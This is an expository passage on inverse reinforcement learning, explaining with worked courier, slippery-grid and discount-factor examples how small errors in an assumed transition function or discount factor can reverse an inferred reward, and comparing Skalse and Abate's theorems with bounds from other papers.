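Suppose $\tau_E=\tau_T$, so the demonstrator has the correct transition function and the learner does not. Then $\tau_A\neq\tau_E$, and there is an $R^\dagger$ that is invisible under $\tau_A$ and non-trivial under $\tau_E$. The learner's model predicts the same policy for $R^\dagger$ and $-R^\dagger$, although they are at distance 1. The paper's proof ends by showing that this violates condition 2 in the definition of ε-robustness for every $\epsilon$ below 1.

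Condition 2 concerns demonstrations that match the learner's model, which these do not, but the same component also makes condition 1 fail. If $R_H$ fits the real demonstrations, then so does $R_H+\alpha R^\dagger$ for every $\alpha$. As $\alpha \to \infty$, the policy order of this reward approaches that of $R^\dagger$, and as $\alpha \to -\infty$ it approaches the opposite order. The learner can therefore return either of two rewards that are nearly 1 apart. By the triangle inequality, their distances from $R^*$ add up to nearly 1 or more, so at least one of them is nearly 0.5 or more from $R^*$.

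If the true reward is not trivial, the worse of the two is further away than that. $R^*$ makes some angle with $R^\dagger$ and the supplementary angle with $-R^\dagger$, and one of these is at least 90 degrees, so one of the two rewards approaches a distance of at least 0.71 from $R^*$. This holds for every non-trivial true reward, so the inference can go badly wrong even when the demonstrator's preferences are ordinary.

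For the learner that wrongly assumes an unreliable ferry, the formula gives $R^\dagger=1.5$ for reaching the customer by ferry and −1 for landing at the village. Subtracting $2R^\dagger$ from the inferred reward gives the altered reward that favoured the road by 1.3 with the real ferry, and subtracting more than $0.7R^\dagger$ reverses the inferred preference. If the learner had the right probability for the ferry, adding $\alpha R^\dagger$ would change its prediction, and the demonstrations would rule out the altered rewards.

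### When the demonstrator has the world wrong

Now suppose $\tau_E=\tau_A$, so the learner's model is accurate but the demonstrator acts on false beliefs. For a Boltzmann-rational or MCE learner, all the rewards that fit the demonstrations then have the same policy order under $\tau_E$. However, demonstrators with different rewards can produce the same demonstrations. Some reward $R^\dagger$ has no effect on behavior under $\tau_T$ but is non-trivial under $\tau_E$, so demonstrators with rewards $R^\dagger$ and $-R^\dagger$ behave identically. These two rewards are at distance 1, so by the triangle inequality the learner's inferred reward is at least 0.5 from one of them.

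Two couriers both wrongly believe that the ferry gets through only four times in ten. One has the original reward. The other has that reward minus $R^\dagger$, which pays 8 for reaching the customer by ferry and 0.5 for landing at the village. Given their beliefs, both see the ferry as 0.1 worse than the road, and both take it 38 per cent of the time. With the real ferry, the ferry is better by 0.3 under the first courier's reward, and the road is better by 0.7 under the second's. A learner that knows the true probability infers a fare of 0.9 for both couriers, which makes the road better by 0.1. The inferred reward therefore ranks the policies correctly for the second courier but in reverse for the first.

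A learner that knew the couriers' beliefs exactly would still face this problem, because the two couriers' policies are identical and the argument above assumes nothing about the learner's model. An accurate $\tau$ corrects a learner's mistake, but when the demonstrator is mistaken, even an exact description of the mistake does not determine what the demonstrator would want in the actual environment.

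Since $\tau_A$ and $\tau_T$ differ, $\tau_E$ must differ from at least one of them, so at least one of these two arguments applies, which completes the proof. If $\tau_E$ differs from both, both arguments apply.

For the two noisy models, Boltzmann-rational and MCE, the inferred reward can be much further than 0.5 from the true one. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator who wants $R^\dagger$ but cannot see its effects chooses at random, and the learner returns a trivial reward, which is exactly 0.5 from the truth. The distance is larger for some other true rewards. Under both models, any policy that gives every action some probability is the policy of some reward, whatever $\tau$ is. So there is a reward $R_0$ under which the mistaken demonstrator behaves as the learner would expect of an agent with reward $R^\dagger$. Let the true reward be $R_0-\alpha R^\dagger$ with a large $\alpha$. The demonstrator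 still behaves as it would under $R_0$, because it cannot see the effects of $R^\dagger$. The learner therefore infers a reward with the policy order of $R^\dagger$, while the true policy order is close to the opposite. The distance approaches 1 as $\alpha$ grows, so no guarantee below 1 is possible, and in the worst case both models do worse than a learner that ignores the demonstrations and returns a trivial reward.

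The result does not come from the choice of distance either. Any distance that bounds regret from above with a constant $U$ must keep opposite rewards at least $1/U$ apart, because optimizing one when the other is correct can give a regret as large as the whole gap between the best policy and the worst. Half of that separation would replace 0.5 in the theorem.

If the learner and the demonstrator both have the right transition function and the environment changes afterwards, then $\tau_A=\tau_T$, so there is no misspecification and the theorem does not apply. The lemma about $R^\dagger$ still applies, with $\tau_E$ as the new transition function. Skalse and Abate conclude in *Partial Identifiability* that no learner based on a model that ignores S'-redistribution can guarantee transfer to arbitrary new dynamics.

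Some ways of moving reward between next states are harmless whatever the transition probabilities. Skalse and Abate (2023) give an example in which one reward function gives 1 if a certain action leaves the agent where it is and 0.5 if the action takes it to a second state. Another reward function swaps these two values, and both are zero everywhere else. The two rank every pair of policies the same way, because both favour the policy that takes the action more often in discounted terms. Moving reward between next states can be harmful when it can change the sign of an action's advantage.

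### A slippery grid

Skalse and Abate also illustrate the theorem with a square grid whose edges wrap around, as in Pac-Man. The agent can move up, down, left or right. In one version, it always moves as intended. In the slippery version, it moves in the intended direction or along either of the two neighbouring diagonals, each with probability one third, so an attempt to move right can end up-right or down-right.

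They describe two rewards that depend only on the direction of the agent's move. The two are equivalent in the slippery grid and opposite in the other. These values have that property:

| Direction of the actual move | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | −1 |
| Up-right or down-right | 1 | 2 |
| Up or down | 0 | 0 |
| Up-left or down-left | −1 | −2 |
| Left | −1 | 1 |

On slippery ground, choosing "right" earns an average of $(1+1+1)/3=1$ under A and $(-1+2+2)/3=1$ under B. "Left" earns −1 under both. "Up" and "down" earn 0 under both because the rewards for the two diagonal moves cancel. Without slips, diagonal moves never occur, and B's remaining rewards are the negatives of A's.

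Suppose the real grid has no slips, the demonstrator knows this, and the true reward is A. All squares are alike, so only the immediate reward matters. With $\beta=1$, the demonstrator goes right 53 per cent of the time, up and down 20 per cent each, and left 7 per cent. For a learner that assumes slips, both A and B would produce exactly these frequencies under its model. If it returns B, a robot that optimises B in the real grid will always go left, which is the worst possible policy under A.

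Skalse and Abate reverse the example, taking the demonstrations from the slippery grid and making the comparison in the grid without slips. An observer who sees someone steer right on the slippery grid cannot tell whether that person likes going right or only likes the diagonals, even though these preferences lead in opposite directions when there are no slips.

Large slips are not necessary. If the learner assumes that the agent slips only 1 per cent of the time, split equally between the two diagonals, then B needs 199 for the right-hand diagonals and −199 for the left-hand ones:

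$$0.99\times(-1)+0.01\times199=1.$$

The two rewards still make identical predictions in the learner's model and are still exact opposites in the real grid. Most people would find a reward of 199 for an accidental diagonal step implausible, but the demonstrations provide no evidence against it.

### One wrong pair and many wrong pairs

The proof needs only one state-action pair where the transition functions differ. With just one such pair, the damage has a definite shape. Suppose a Boltzmann-rational or MCE learner has the world wrong at $(s,a)$ and nowhere else. Then every reward that fits the demonstrations satisfies

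$$J_H(\pi)=J^*(\pi)+c\cdot n_\pi(s,a)+\text{constant},$$

where $J_H$ and $J^*$ are expected returns in the real world, and $n_\pi(s,a)$ is how often policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later visits discounted. The number $c$ can be anything. If it is very large, the inferred reward mostly rewards taking $a$ in $s$ as often as possible, and if it is far below zero, it mostly rewards avoiding it. But two policies that take the action equally often keep their true order, whatever $c$ is. A wrong probability for the ferry can distort every comparison that involves the ferry, while two policies that never use it still compare correctly.

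In the grid, the learner's model is wrong everywhere, and the inferred reward may preserve none of the true order. For each state-action pair, let $m$ be the average reward that the demonstrations require on slippery ground, and let $x$ be any number. If the straight move has reward $x$ and each diagonal has reward $(3m-x)/2$, the average on slippery ground is $m$, as required, but the reward in the real grid is $x$. Reward B is built this way, with $m=1$ and $x=-1$ for moves to the right.

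Since $x$ can vary from pair to pair, the learner could just as well infer that the demonstrator prefers one particular square. Let $x$ be 10 for every move into that square and 0 for every other move. This reward fits the demonstrator's drift to the right perfectly, and its optimal policy in the real grid is to go to the chosen square and then step in and out of it forever.

Skalse and Abate note in the same appendix that, in general, if $\tau_A$ and $\tau_E$ differ at every state-action pair, the inferred reward can have any policy order that some reward produces in the real world. The same holds if the learner is wrong about all but one action in each state, because potential shaping can match the reward of the remaining action to any required value without changing the policy order.

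### The earlier result on optimal policies

Skalse and Abate (2023) had already proved a version of the theorem for optimal policies. If $\tau_A\neq\tau_T$ and both behavioural models ignore S'-redistribution, there is no guarantee that the inferred reward has the same optimal policies as the true one. The proof has a similar structure. The guarantee requires that neither the learner's model nor the demonstrator's gives the same policy for two rewards whose optimal policies differ under the true transition function $\tau_E$. A model that ignores S'-redistribution meets this requirement only if its own transition function is $\tau_E$. Since $\tau_A\neq\tau_T$, at least one of the two models fails to meet it.

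Skalse and Abate presumed at the time that a nearly correct $\tau$ would lead to nearly correct policies, and they named a version of the theorem with distances as an especially interesting next step. Their 2024 paper gave such a version and showed that the presumption is wrong in the worst case.

However small the difference between $\tau_A$ and $\tau_T$, some reward that fits the observed behaviour is large enough for that difference to reverse the ranking of policies. For a fixed reward, a small change in the transition probabilities changes every policy's return only slightly. But the learner searches for rewards that fit, and these can be arbitrarily large.

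A large distance and a different optimal policy are separate failures. The pair $R^\dagger$ and $-R^\dagger$ is enough to establish both, because the best policies under one reward are the worst under the other.

### Policies computed from Q-values

The theorem's only condition on the behavioural model is that S'-redistribution does not change its predictions. In the Bellman equation for $Q^*$, the reward appears only inside an average over next states, so redistribution with $\tau$ leaves $Q^*$ unchanged. The theorem therefore covers any demonstrator whose policy depends on the reward only through $Q^*$. Examples include an agent who takes the best action nine times out of ten and otherwise picks at random, one who accepts any action within 1 point of the best, one who is more careless in some states than in others, and even one who always chooses the worst action. The theorem also covers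 the MCE model, which uses the soft Q-function, because the reward enters that function through the same kind of average.

A lemma in the 2023 paper by Skalse and Abate leads to the same conclusion another way. If a learner cannot reliably recover the reward from an object such as the table of Q-values, then it cannot recover it from anything computed from that object. Turning Q-values into a policy can discard information about the reward but cannot add any. So even a learner that could read the demonstrator's Q-values directly, without any noise from behaviour, would face the same ambiguity if it had $\tau$ wrong. The theorem in the longer paper covers this case because it allows $f_\tau$ to produce any kind of output, including policies.

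Skalse and Abate expect almost all sensible behavioural models to meet the condition, since redistribution does not change the expected return of any policy. The clearest exceptions are models of agents who care about the spread of outcomes as well as their average. A risk-averse agent might accept a certain reward of 1 but refuse a gamble that pays either −149 or 151, so the rewards in the first table would not all predict the same behaviour for such an agent. People are often sensitive to risk, although most work on IRL assumes that they are not. The proof above does not apply to a risk-averse demonstrator, but this does not show that the learner would tolerate a wrong $\tau$.

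Skalse and Abate were only mildly surprised that a learner needs the right transition function. They were more surprised by the parallel result for the discount factor, which involves potential shaping instead of S'-redistribution.

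## The effect of a wrong discount factor

An error of 0.01 in the discount factor can reverse the inferred reward, even if the learner knows the transition function exactly.

Suppose an agent in state $s_0$ can go directly to the final state $s_2$ for a reward of 1, or go through an intermediate state $s_1$ for a reward of 0 on the first step and 2 on the second. With a discount factor of 0.90, the detour has a value of $0+0.90\times2=1.8$, which is 0.8 more than the direct route. If the agent is Boltzmann-rational with $\beta=1$, it takes the detour 69 per cent of the time.

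The learner assumes a discount factor of 0.91. It knows $\beta$, knows that the direct route pays 1, and has unlimited data. It works out, correctly, that the detour is worth 1.8 to the agent. It then has to split that value between two unknown numbers, the reward $a$ for the first step and the reward $b$ for the second. Its model requires only that

$$a+0.91b=1.8.$$

At the agent's real discount factor, the detour is worth

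$$a+0.90b=(a+0.91b)-0.01b=1.8-0.01b,$$

and the demonstrations put no limit on $b$.

| $a$ | $b$ | Detour at 0.91 | Detour at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.02 | 2 | 1.80 | 1.78 |
| −71 | 80 | 1.80 | 1.00 |
| −91.02 | 102 | 1.80 | 0.78 |
| 92.8 | −100 | 1.80 | 2.80 |

The rewards in all four rows imply that the agent takes the detour 69 per cent of the time. The first row is harmless because it undervalues the detour by only 0.02. Under the third, an agent with a discount factor of 0.90 should go straight to $s_2$, whereas the real agent prefers the detour. This is the only real decision in the environment, so the third reward is at STARC distance 1 from the true one. The learner cannot infer the true rewards, 0 and 2, because with a discount factor of 0.91 they would make the detour worth 1.82, and the agent would take it 69.4 per cent of the time instead of 69.0.

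The rows differ by potential shaping with a discount factor of 0.91. Going from the first row to the third subtracts 91 from the first reward and adds 100 to the second. An agent with a discount factor of 0.91 values a reward of 100 one step later at 91, so the change makes no difference to it. An agent with a discount factor of 0.90 values that reward at 90, so the change lowers its discounted return by 1. A change ten times as large would lower it by 10.

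A smaller error in the discount factor can still reverse the preference, but only with a larger exchange. With an assumed value of 0.901, the preference reverses once $b$ exceeds 800, and with 0.9001, once $b$ exceeds 8,000. If the assumed value is too low, the reversal requires a large negative $b$.

### The theorem and its one requirement

Let $f_\gamma$ be a behavioural model that uses $\gamma$ and whose prediction never changes under potential shaping with $\gamma$. If $\gamma_A\neq\gamma_T$, then $f_{\gamma_A}$ is not $\epsilon$-robust to misspecification with $f_{\gamma_T}$ for any $\epsilon<0.5$, whichever $\gamma_E$ is used to compute the STARC distance. This is Theorem 4 in *Quantifying the Sensitivity*, where Skalse and Abate explain it with the same three states but without numbers, and Theorem 74 in the longer *Partial Identifiability*. *Partial Identifiability* also shows that,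 with a wrong $\gamma$, the inferred reward is not guaranteed to have the same optimal policies as the true one.

The optimality, Boltzmann-rational and MCE models all meet the condition on $f_\gamma$. Skalse and Abate expect any model that discounts exponentially (by a constant factor per step) to meet it too.

The theorem also requires a non-trivial transition function, meaning that in at least one state, two actions lead to different probabilities for the next state. The second courier's choice between ferry, road and rail is trivial in this sense, because all three bring her back to the depot. Her choice today doesn't affect what she can earn tomorrow, so the differences between her Q-values equal the differences between today's rewards, whatever her discount factor. A learner with the wrong $\gamma$ would still rank the three routes correctly. Almost any environment that calls for planning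 is non-trivial.

The proof has the same two cases as the proof for transition functions, with shaping in place of redistribution. It again needs an invisible reward component $R^\dagger$, and any potential function $\Phi$ supplies a candidate, $\gamma_A\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$. A learner that assumes $\gamma_A$ cannot detect this component. To see its effect under $\gamma_E$, split it in two:

$$\gamma_A\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)=\big[\gamma_E\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)\big]+(\gamma_A-\gamma_E)\,\Phi(s').$$

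The part in brackets is potential shaping with $\gamma_E$, so it doesn't change the ranking of policies under $\gamma_E$. The other part is a reward that depends only on the state the agent arrives in. It is zero if $\gamma_A=\gamma_E$. Otherwise it can be any function of that state, because $\Phi$ can be any function. In a non-trivial environment, the agent's actions affect where it arrives, so some of these rewards change the ranking of policies.

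### Which comparisons survive

Suppose $\gamma_E=\gamma_T$, so the only mistake is the learner's. For a Boltzmann-rational learner, one reward that always fits the demonstrations is

$$R^*(s,a,s')+(\gamma_T-\gamma_A)\,V^*(s'),$$

where $V^*(s')$ is what state $s'$ is really worth to the agent. The correction exactly offsets the wrong discount factor, so every action keeps its true Q-value. (For an MCE learner, the soft value takes the place of $V^*$.) In the example, $s_1$ is worth 2 to the agent, so the correction to the first reward is $-0.01\times2=-0.02$. This is the harmless first row of the table.

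The other rewards that fit differ from this one by shaping with $\gamma_A$ and by changes that do not matter. Together with the split above, this means that, apart from changes that are harmless under $\gamma_T$, the learner can return

$$R_H(s,a,s')=R^*(s,a,s')+g(s')$$

for any function $g$ at all.

A learner with the wrong $\gamma$ still gets some comparisons right. If two actions in a state lead to the same next states with the same probabilities, then $g$ adds the same amount to both, and the learner ranks them correctly. For example, if a courier can take either a scenic lane or the main one from the village to the customer and prefers the scenic lane, the learner would still infer that preference. More generally, the learner ranks two policies correctly if they have the same expected discounted number of arrivals in each state.

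A wrong discount factor can distort comparisons between policies that arrive in different states. If the demonstrator cares only about where she arrives, the true reward $R^*$ is a function of $s'$. The learner can then choose $g=-2R^*$ and infer $-R^*$, the exact opposite of what she wants, at distance 1 from the true reward. A wrong probability for one action distorts only comparisons that involve that action, but the discount factor applies in every state, so an error in it can distort comparisons throughout the environment.

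The ambiguity arises because the agent's choices in a state reveal the differences between the Q-values of its actions but not the value of the state, and shaping changes only that value. If the learner in the example could also observe that $s_1$ is worth 2 to the agent, it would have to set $b=2$, and then $a=-0.02$. The inferred reward could still be badly wrong if the agent's real reward contained large rewards that offset each other. With true rewards of −90 and 102, the detour is again worth 1.8, but the learner would infer −91.02 and 102 and reverse the preference.

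With a wrong transition function, by contrast, even a full table of Q-values would not remove the ambiguity.

### Using the reward with a different discount factor

The other case in the proof has $\gamma_E\neq\gamma_T$, meaning that someone evaluates the inferred reward with a discount factor different from the demonstrator's. For example, two agents might both have a discount factor of 0.90. On the detour, one receives rewards of 0 and then 2, and the other receives 90 and then −98.

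| Rewards on the detour | Worth at 0.90 | Worth at 0.91 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, then 2 | 1.80 | 1.82 |
| 90, then −98 | 1.80 | 0.82 |

The two agents behave identically, so no learner can tell them apart. But at a discount factor of 0.91, the direct route is better for the second agent, because a more patient agent gives more weight to the later penalty of 98.

This problem remains even when the learner knows $\gamma_T$ exactly. A learner that correctly assumes 0.90 may return either reward, since both give the right ranking at 0.90. But if a planner uses the second reward with a discount factor of 0.91, perhaps to be slightly more patient than the person it serves, it will choose the direct route whether or not the person would have wanted that. In their longer paper, Skalse and Abate conclude that a learner whose model is unaffected by shaping cannot guarantee that its reward transfers to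 a new discount factor. The worst-case distance between two rewards that fit is 1, the maximum.

### How well anyone knows a discount factor

An analyst is unlikely to know a person's discount factor to two decimal places. If one step is a year, a discount factor of 0.90 corresponds to an annual interest rate of 11.1 per cent, and 0.91 to 9.9 per cent. Skalse and Abate cite a large literature estimating how fast people discount, including a 2009 meta-analysis by Marco Percoco and Peter Nijkamp, and note that its estimates vary fairly widely. If studies disagree this widely, an analyst cannot rely on them to distinguish 0.90 from 0.91.

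*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites research by Richard Thaler, James Mazur and others, published between 1981 and 2002, that favours hyperbolic discounting over a constant discount factor. A hyperbolic discounter weights a reward $t$ steps away by $1/(1+kt)$, where $k$ is a positive constant, instead of by $\gamma^t$.

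A hyperbolic discounter with $k=1/9$ gives a reward one step away a weight of 0.90, so an analyst who studies her choices between rewards now and rewards one step away will estimate $\gamma=0.90$. She gives a reward ten steps away a weight of 0.47, where a constant factor of 0.90 would give 0.35. An analyst who studies her choices between rewards now and rewards ten steps away will therefore estimate $\gamma=0.93$. Each estimate is correct for the delay studied, but neither predicts her behaviour at other delays.

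Hyperbolic discounters can also change their minds without learning anything new. Skalse and Abate illustrate this with a gym membership example in which $k=1$. Buying the membership gives a reward of $-1$, exercising one step later gives $-16$, and the benefit one step after that gives $30$. Going home at any point gives $0$ and ends the process.

- Before buying, the whole plan is worth $-1-16/2+30/3=1$, so it beats going home.
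- After buying, exercising is worth $-16+30/2=-1$, so going home is better.

Researchers have observed such preference reversals in experiments with people, and they are one of the main reasons to prefer the hyperbolic model. Exponential discounting is the only kind that never produces these reversals, a result that Skalse and Abate credit to earlier work.

### Does the theorem cover hyperbolic discounters?

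In *Quantifying the Sensitivity*, Skalse and Abate leave open whether a similar theorem holds for policies that use hyperbolic discounting. Their later paper on the subject instead examines what a learner can infer when it knows the agent's discount function. They find that when the agent discounts non-exponentially, even a learner with a correct model generally cannot infer enough to identify the correct optimal policy.

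Part of the argument for the original theorem also applies to hyperbolic discounters. In the three-state example, every decision involves a delay of at most one step, so a hyperbolic agent with $k=1/9$ values the detour at 1.8 and takes it 69 per cent of the time, just like an exponential agent with $\gamma_T=0.90$. A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.91 can again infer rewards of −91.02 and 102. With those rewards, the detour would be worth 0.78 to the hyperbolic agent.

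A general theorem would also need a measure of the distance between two rewards for such an agent, and the STARC distance assumes a single ranking of policies. The gym member ranks the same plan differently before and after buying, so it is unclear which ranking should count. She might stick to her original plan, give it up when she reaches the gym, or foresee that she will give it up and never buy. Skalse and Abate therefore define three behavioural models. They also restrict most of their results to environments that always end, because hyperbolic weights shrink so slowly that a reward of 1 at every step forever would have infinite value.

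### Deliberately shortened horizons

Some evidence seems to suggest the opposite. In *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2023) found that a learner can do better if it deliberately assumes a discount factor below the true one. A lower discount factor shortens the agent's horizon, which is how far ahead it plans. With a factor of 0.99, rewards a hundred steps away still matter, while with 0.9 they hardly count.

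Xu and colleagues tested two algorithms on four simulated grid tasks, two with a few goal squares and two in which rewards depended on nearby objects. The true discount factor was 0.99. For each amount of demonstration data, the algorithms inferred a reward with a range of lower discount factors and computed the best policy using the same factor. The researchers counted the states in which that policy chose a different action from the expert's. In all four tasks, and for both algorithms, the discount factor that produced the fewest such states was below 0.99.

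Their explanation is overfitting. With few demonstrations, the learner has to guess what the expert would do in states it has not seen. If distant rewards count for a lot, many different policies are consistent with the data, and the learner can easily pick a wrong one. If they count for little, there are fewer policies to choose from, but the learner's planning becomes short-sighted. Let $\hat\gamma$ be the assumed factor, $\gamma_0$ the true one, $N$ the number of demonstrated actions and $R_{\max}$ the largest possible reward. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the value that the learner's policy loses is at most

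$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\hat\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\ln\frac{|S||\Pi_{\hat\gamma}|}{\delta}}+\frac{\gamma_0-\hat\gamma}{(1-\gamma_0)(1-\hat\gamma)}R_{\max},$$

where $|\Pi_{\hat\gamma}|$ is the number of policies that can be optimal with factor $\hat\gamma$. As $\hat\gamma$ rises, the first term grows and the second shrinks, so the best value can lie in between.

The bound shows the direction of the trade-off better than its size. With $R_{\max}=1$ and $\gamma_0=0.99$, a policy can lose at most 100, and the second term alone is 50 when $\hat\gamma$ is 0.98. The claim that $|\Pi_{\hat\gamma}|$ grows with $\hat\gamma$ needs the strong assumption that, in each state, the same action has the highest immediate reward under every candidate reward function. Without this assumption, any deterministic policy is optimal at every discount factor under a reward of 1 for the actions it takes and 0 for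 all others, so the number of policies would not depend on $\hat\gamma$. The experiments support the practical advice more directly than the theory does.

None of this contradicts the theorem, because Xu and colleagues judge the learner by whether it acts like the expert when it plans with the same discount factor used for inference. The rewards of −91.02 and 102 in the three-state example also meet this standard. With a discount factor of 0.91, they make the detour worth 1.8, and the learner copies the agent perfectly. The error appears only when someone uses these rewards with the agent's real discount factor, or reads them as a description of what the agent wants.

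The two results also concern different rewards. The proof by Xu and colleagues relies on a theorem that some reward consistent with the data is close to the true one, while Skalse and Abate show that some other consistent reward is far from it. Both can be true, as the first and third rows of the table illustrate. Xu and colleagues also allow only rewards between 0 and $R_{\max}$, which limits how large the offsetting rewards can be. They study the case where data is scarce, whereas Skalse and Abate's theorem assumes that the learner knows the policy exactly.

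In one of their results, the algorithm based on Ng and Russell's original method made few errors with plenty of data, even when the assumed discount factor was very low, because it could match the expert's actions one step at a time without looking ahead. Similarly, a learner that assumed $\gamma_A=0$ in the three-state example would infer a reward of 1.8 for the first step of the detour. It would take the detour exactly as often as the agent does, but it would not learn that the agent goes that way for the second reward.

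## When small model errors cause only small reward errors

Skalse and Abate prove that an arbitrarily small error in $\tau$ or $\gamma$ can reverse an inferred reward. Other researchers have proved bounds on the harm from such errors, and these bounds shrink to zero as the error does. Both results can hold because a small error does harm only when rewards are large. In the three-state example, the learner's preference reverses only when $b$, the reward for the second step, exceeds 80 for an error of 0.01 in the discount factor, or 800 for an error of 0.001. If rewards are unbounded, some reward is large enough to reverse the preference however small the error is.

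### How large the harmful component must be

Take a Boltzmann-rational learner that has the world wrong, so $\tau_E=\tau_T$. Write $\mathbb{E}_A$ and $\mathbb{E}_T$ for averages over next states under $\tau_A$ and $\tau_T$, and $V_H(s)$ for the value that state $s$ has under the learner's reward and the learner's model. The demonstrator's choice frequencies reveal how far each action falls short of the best one, $A^*(s,a)=Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s)$. The learner finds a reward that produces the same shortfalls in its own model:

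$$\mathbb{E}_A[R_H+\gamma V_H]=A^*+V_H.$$

In the real world, the average reward for the action is then

$$\mathbb{E}_T[R_H]=\big(A^*+V_H-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_T[V_H]\big)+(\mathbb{E}_T-\mathbb{E}_A)[R_H+\gamma V_H].$$

The part in round brackets ranks policies exactly as $R^*$ does, because shaping turns $R^*$ into $A^*$ and $A^*$ into that expression. All the harm comes from the last term, which is the error in the transition function multiplied by the size of the learner's rewards and values.

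Suppose no entry of $R_H$ is larger than $M$ in absolute value. Let $\delta$ be the largest $\ell^1$ distance between $\tau_A$ and $\tau_T$ at any state-action pair, meaning the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. (If the ferry's success rate is off by one percentage point, $\delta=0.02$.) The quantity $R_H+\gamma V_H$ is at most $M/(1-\gamma)$ in size, so the last term is at most $\delta M/(1-\gamma)$. It can help one policy and hurt another by that much at every step, so any change of policy that $R_H$ approves of costs at most

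$$\frac{2\delta M}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

by the true reward. With $\gamma=0.9$ and $\delta=0.001$, this is $0.2M$, while returns can range from $-10M$ to $10M$.

If the learner has the discount factor wrong instead, the harmful term is $(\gamma_T-\gamma_A)\,\mathbb{E}[V_H]$ and the largest cost is

$$\frac{2\,|\gamma_A-\gamma_T|\,M}{(1-\gamma_A)(1-\gamma_T)}.$$

The courier's ferry shows the trade-off between the cap on payments and the error in the assumed probability. Suppose the learner knows the courier's reward except for the two payments that follow the ferry, and considers only payments up to some maximum size. The real ferry gets through with probability 0.8, and she prefers it to the road by 0.3. The table gives the assumed probabilities of getting through for which no reward that fits her behaviour can reverse this preference.

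| Largest payment allowed | Assumed probabilities that are safe |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.776 to 0.860 |
| 100 | 0.7976 to 0.8024 |
| 1,000 | 0.79976 to 0.80024 |

When the cap rises from 100 to 1,000, the margin for error falls to a tenth.

A cap limits the loss in units of reward, but it does not make the STARC distance small. Suppose the second courier, who chooses between ferry, road and rail, values the trips at 10.001, 10 and 9.999. The reward $(9.999, 10, 10.001)$ has the same length and the opposite policy order, so the two are at distance 1. A Boltzmann-rational courier would behave almost identically under either. Skalse and Abate use this construction to prove that fixing the length of every reward does not help a learner tolerate small changes in the demonstrator's policy. A reward of ordinary size can consist almost entirely of shaping, so that policies differ very little in value.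 But the courier loses at most 0.002 a trip if the two rewards are confused, and the bounds above concern this kind of loss.

When the demonstrator's model of the environment is wrong, the same derivation applies with the roles swapped, and $M$ must bound the true reward. The learner cannot enforce this bound, because it can limit only the rewards it infers.

### Some compatible reward and every compatible reward

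A reward is compatible if it explains the demonstrations under the learner's model. Some published bounds guarantee only that at least one compatible reward is close to the true reward.

Alberto Metelli and colleagues proved a bound of this kind for a single agent, and Tian, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Symmetry-Guided Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extended it to several agents. They assume that the expert is optimal and that rewards have the form $R(s,a)$. A reward is then compatible exactly when it can be written as

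$$R(s,a)=V(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}\tau(s'\mid s,a)V(s')-\zeta(s,a),$$

where $V$ is any function of the state and $\zeta$ is a penalty that is zero for actions the expert takes and zero or more for the others. To compare two transition functions, take the true reward, keep its $V$ and $\zeta$, and replace $\tau_T$ by $\tau_A$. The result is compatible under the learner's model. If the learner knows the expert's policy exactly, it differs from the true reward by at most

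$$\gamma\sum_{s'}\big|V(s')\,\big(\tau_T(s'\mid s,a)-\tau_A(s'\mid s,a)\big)\big|.$$

This gap scales with $\gamma$, the state values and the error in $\tau$. If the learner also has to estimate the policy, the bound includes the penalty $\zeta$ for any action that the estimated policy takes but the expert never does.

The $V$ in this bound comes from the true reward, whereas the $V_H$ in the previous subsection's harmful term comes from whichever reward the learner returns. In the three-state example, the true rewards for the detour are 0 and 2. The compatible pair −0.02 and 2 is close to them, as expected from the bound, but −91.02 and 102 are also compatible, and an algorithm that returns them does not violate the bound.

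Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Encoding Dynamic Information in Reward Shaping*, apply the same idea to a learner that estimates the transition function as it goes. Let $\epsilon_\tau$ be the error of the estimate in total variation distance, which is half the $\ell^1$ distance. They prove that each reward in the true compatible set has a counterpart in the estimated set within

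$$\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,|S|\,\epsilon_\tau R_{\max},$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. This again guarantees only that a close reward exists. The bound is also loose. With 100 states and $\gamma=0.99$, it falls below $R_{\max}$ only when $\epsilon_\tau$ is about 0.0001 or less. In addition, $\epsilon_\tau$ averages over the states the training data visits, while the conclusion covers all states, so the estimate has to be accurate in unvisited states too.

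Zhan and colleagues add a bound on the difference in value between the best policy for the true reward in the true world and the best policy for the inferred reward in the estimated world. This bound also shrinks in proportion to $\epsilon_\tau$. Because each policy is scored with the reward and world it was optimized for, the bound does not directly limit how much true reward the learner's policy would lose in the real world.

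### A compatible reward that is exactly right

For the noisy demonstrators, one compatible reward is at distance 0 from the true one, however wrong the learner's model is. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) notes that the logarithm of an MCE demonstrator's policy is a reward that explains the policy. Take $\alpha=1$ and let $R(s,a)=\log\pi(a\mid s)$. The probabilities in each state sum to 1, so every state has a soft value of $\log 1=0$. The expected future value is then 0 after every action, so the agent takes each action with probability $\exp(\log\pi(a\mid s))=\pi(a\mid s)$, as the demonstrator did.

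None of this depends on $\tau$ or $\gamma$, because both only multiply future values, which are zero. The harmful term is zero for the same reason. A learner that returns $\log\pi$ therefore ranks all policies correctly in the demonstrator's own environment, even if its model of that environment is badly wrong. The advantage function $A^*$ plays the same role for a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator.

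The courier takes the ferry 82 per cent of the time, so her log-policy reward is −0.20 for the ferry and −1.70 for the road. This reward ranks the two routes correctly, but it doesn't include the parcel, the fare or the customer. If the ferry starts getting through only four times in ten, the reward still favours the ferry by 1.5, although the courier would now prefer the road. Errors in the model don't affect this reward because it doesn't separate what she wants from the circumstances in which she chose.

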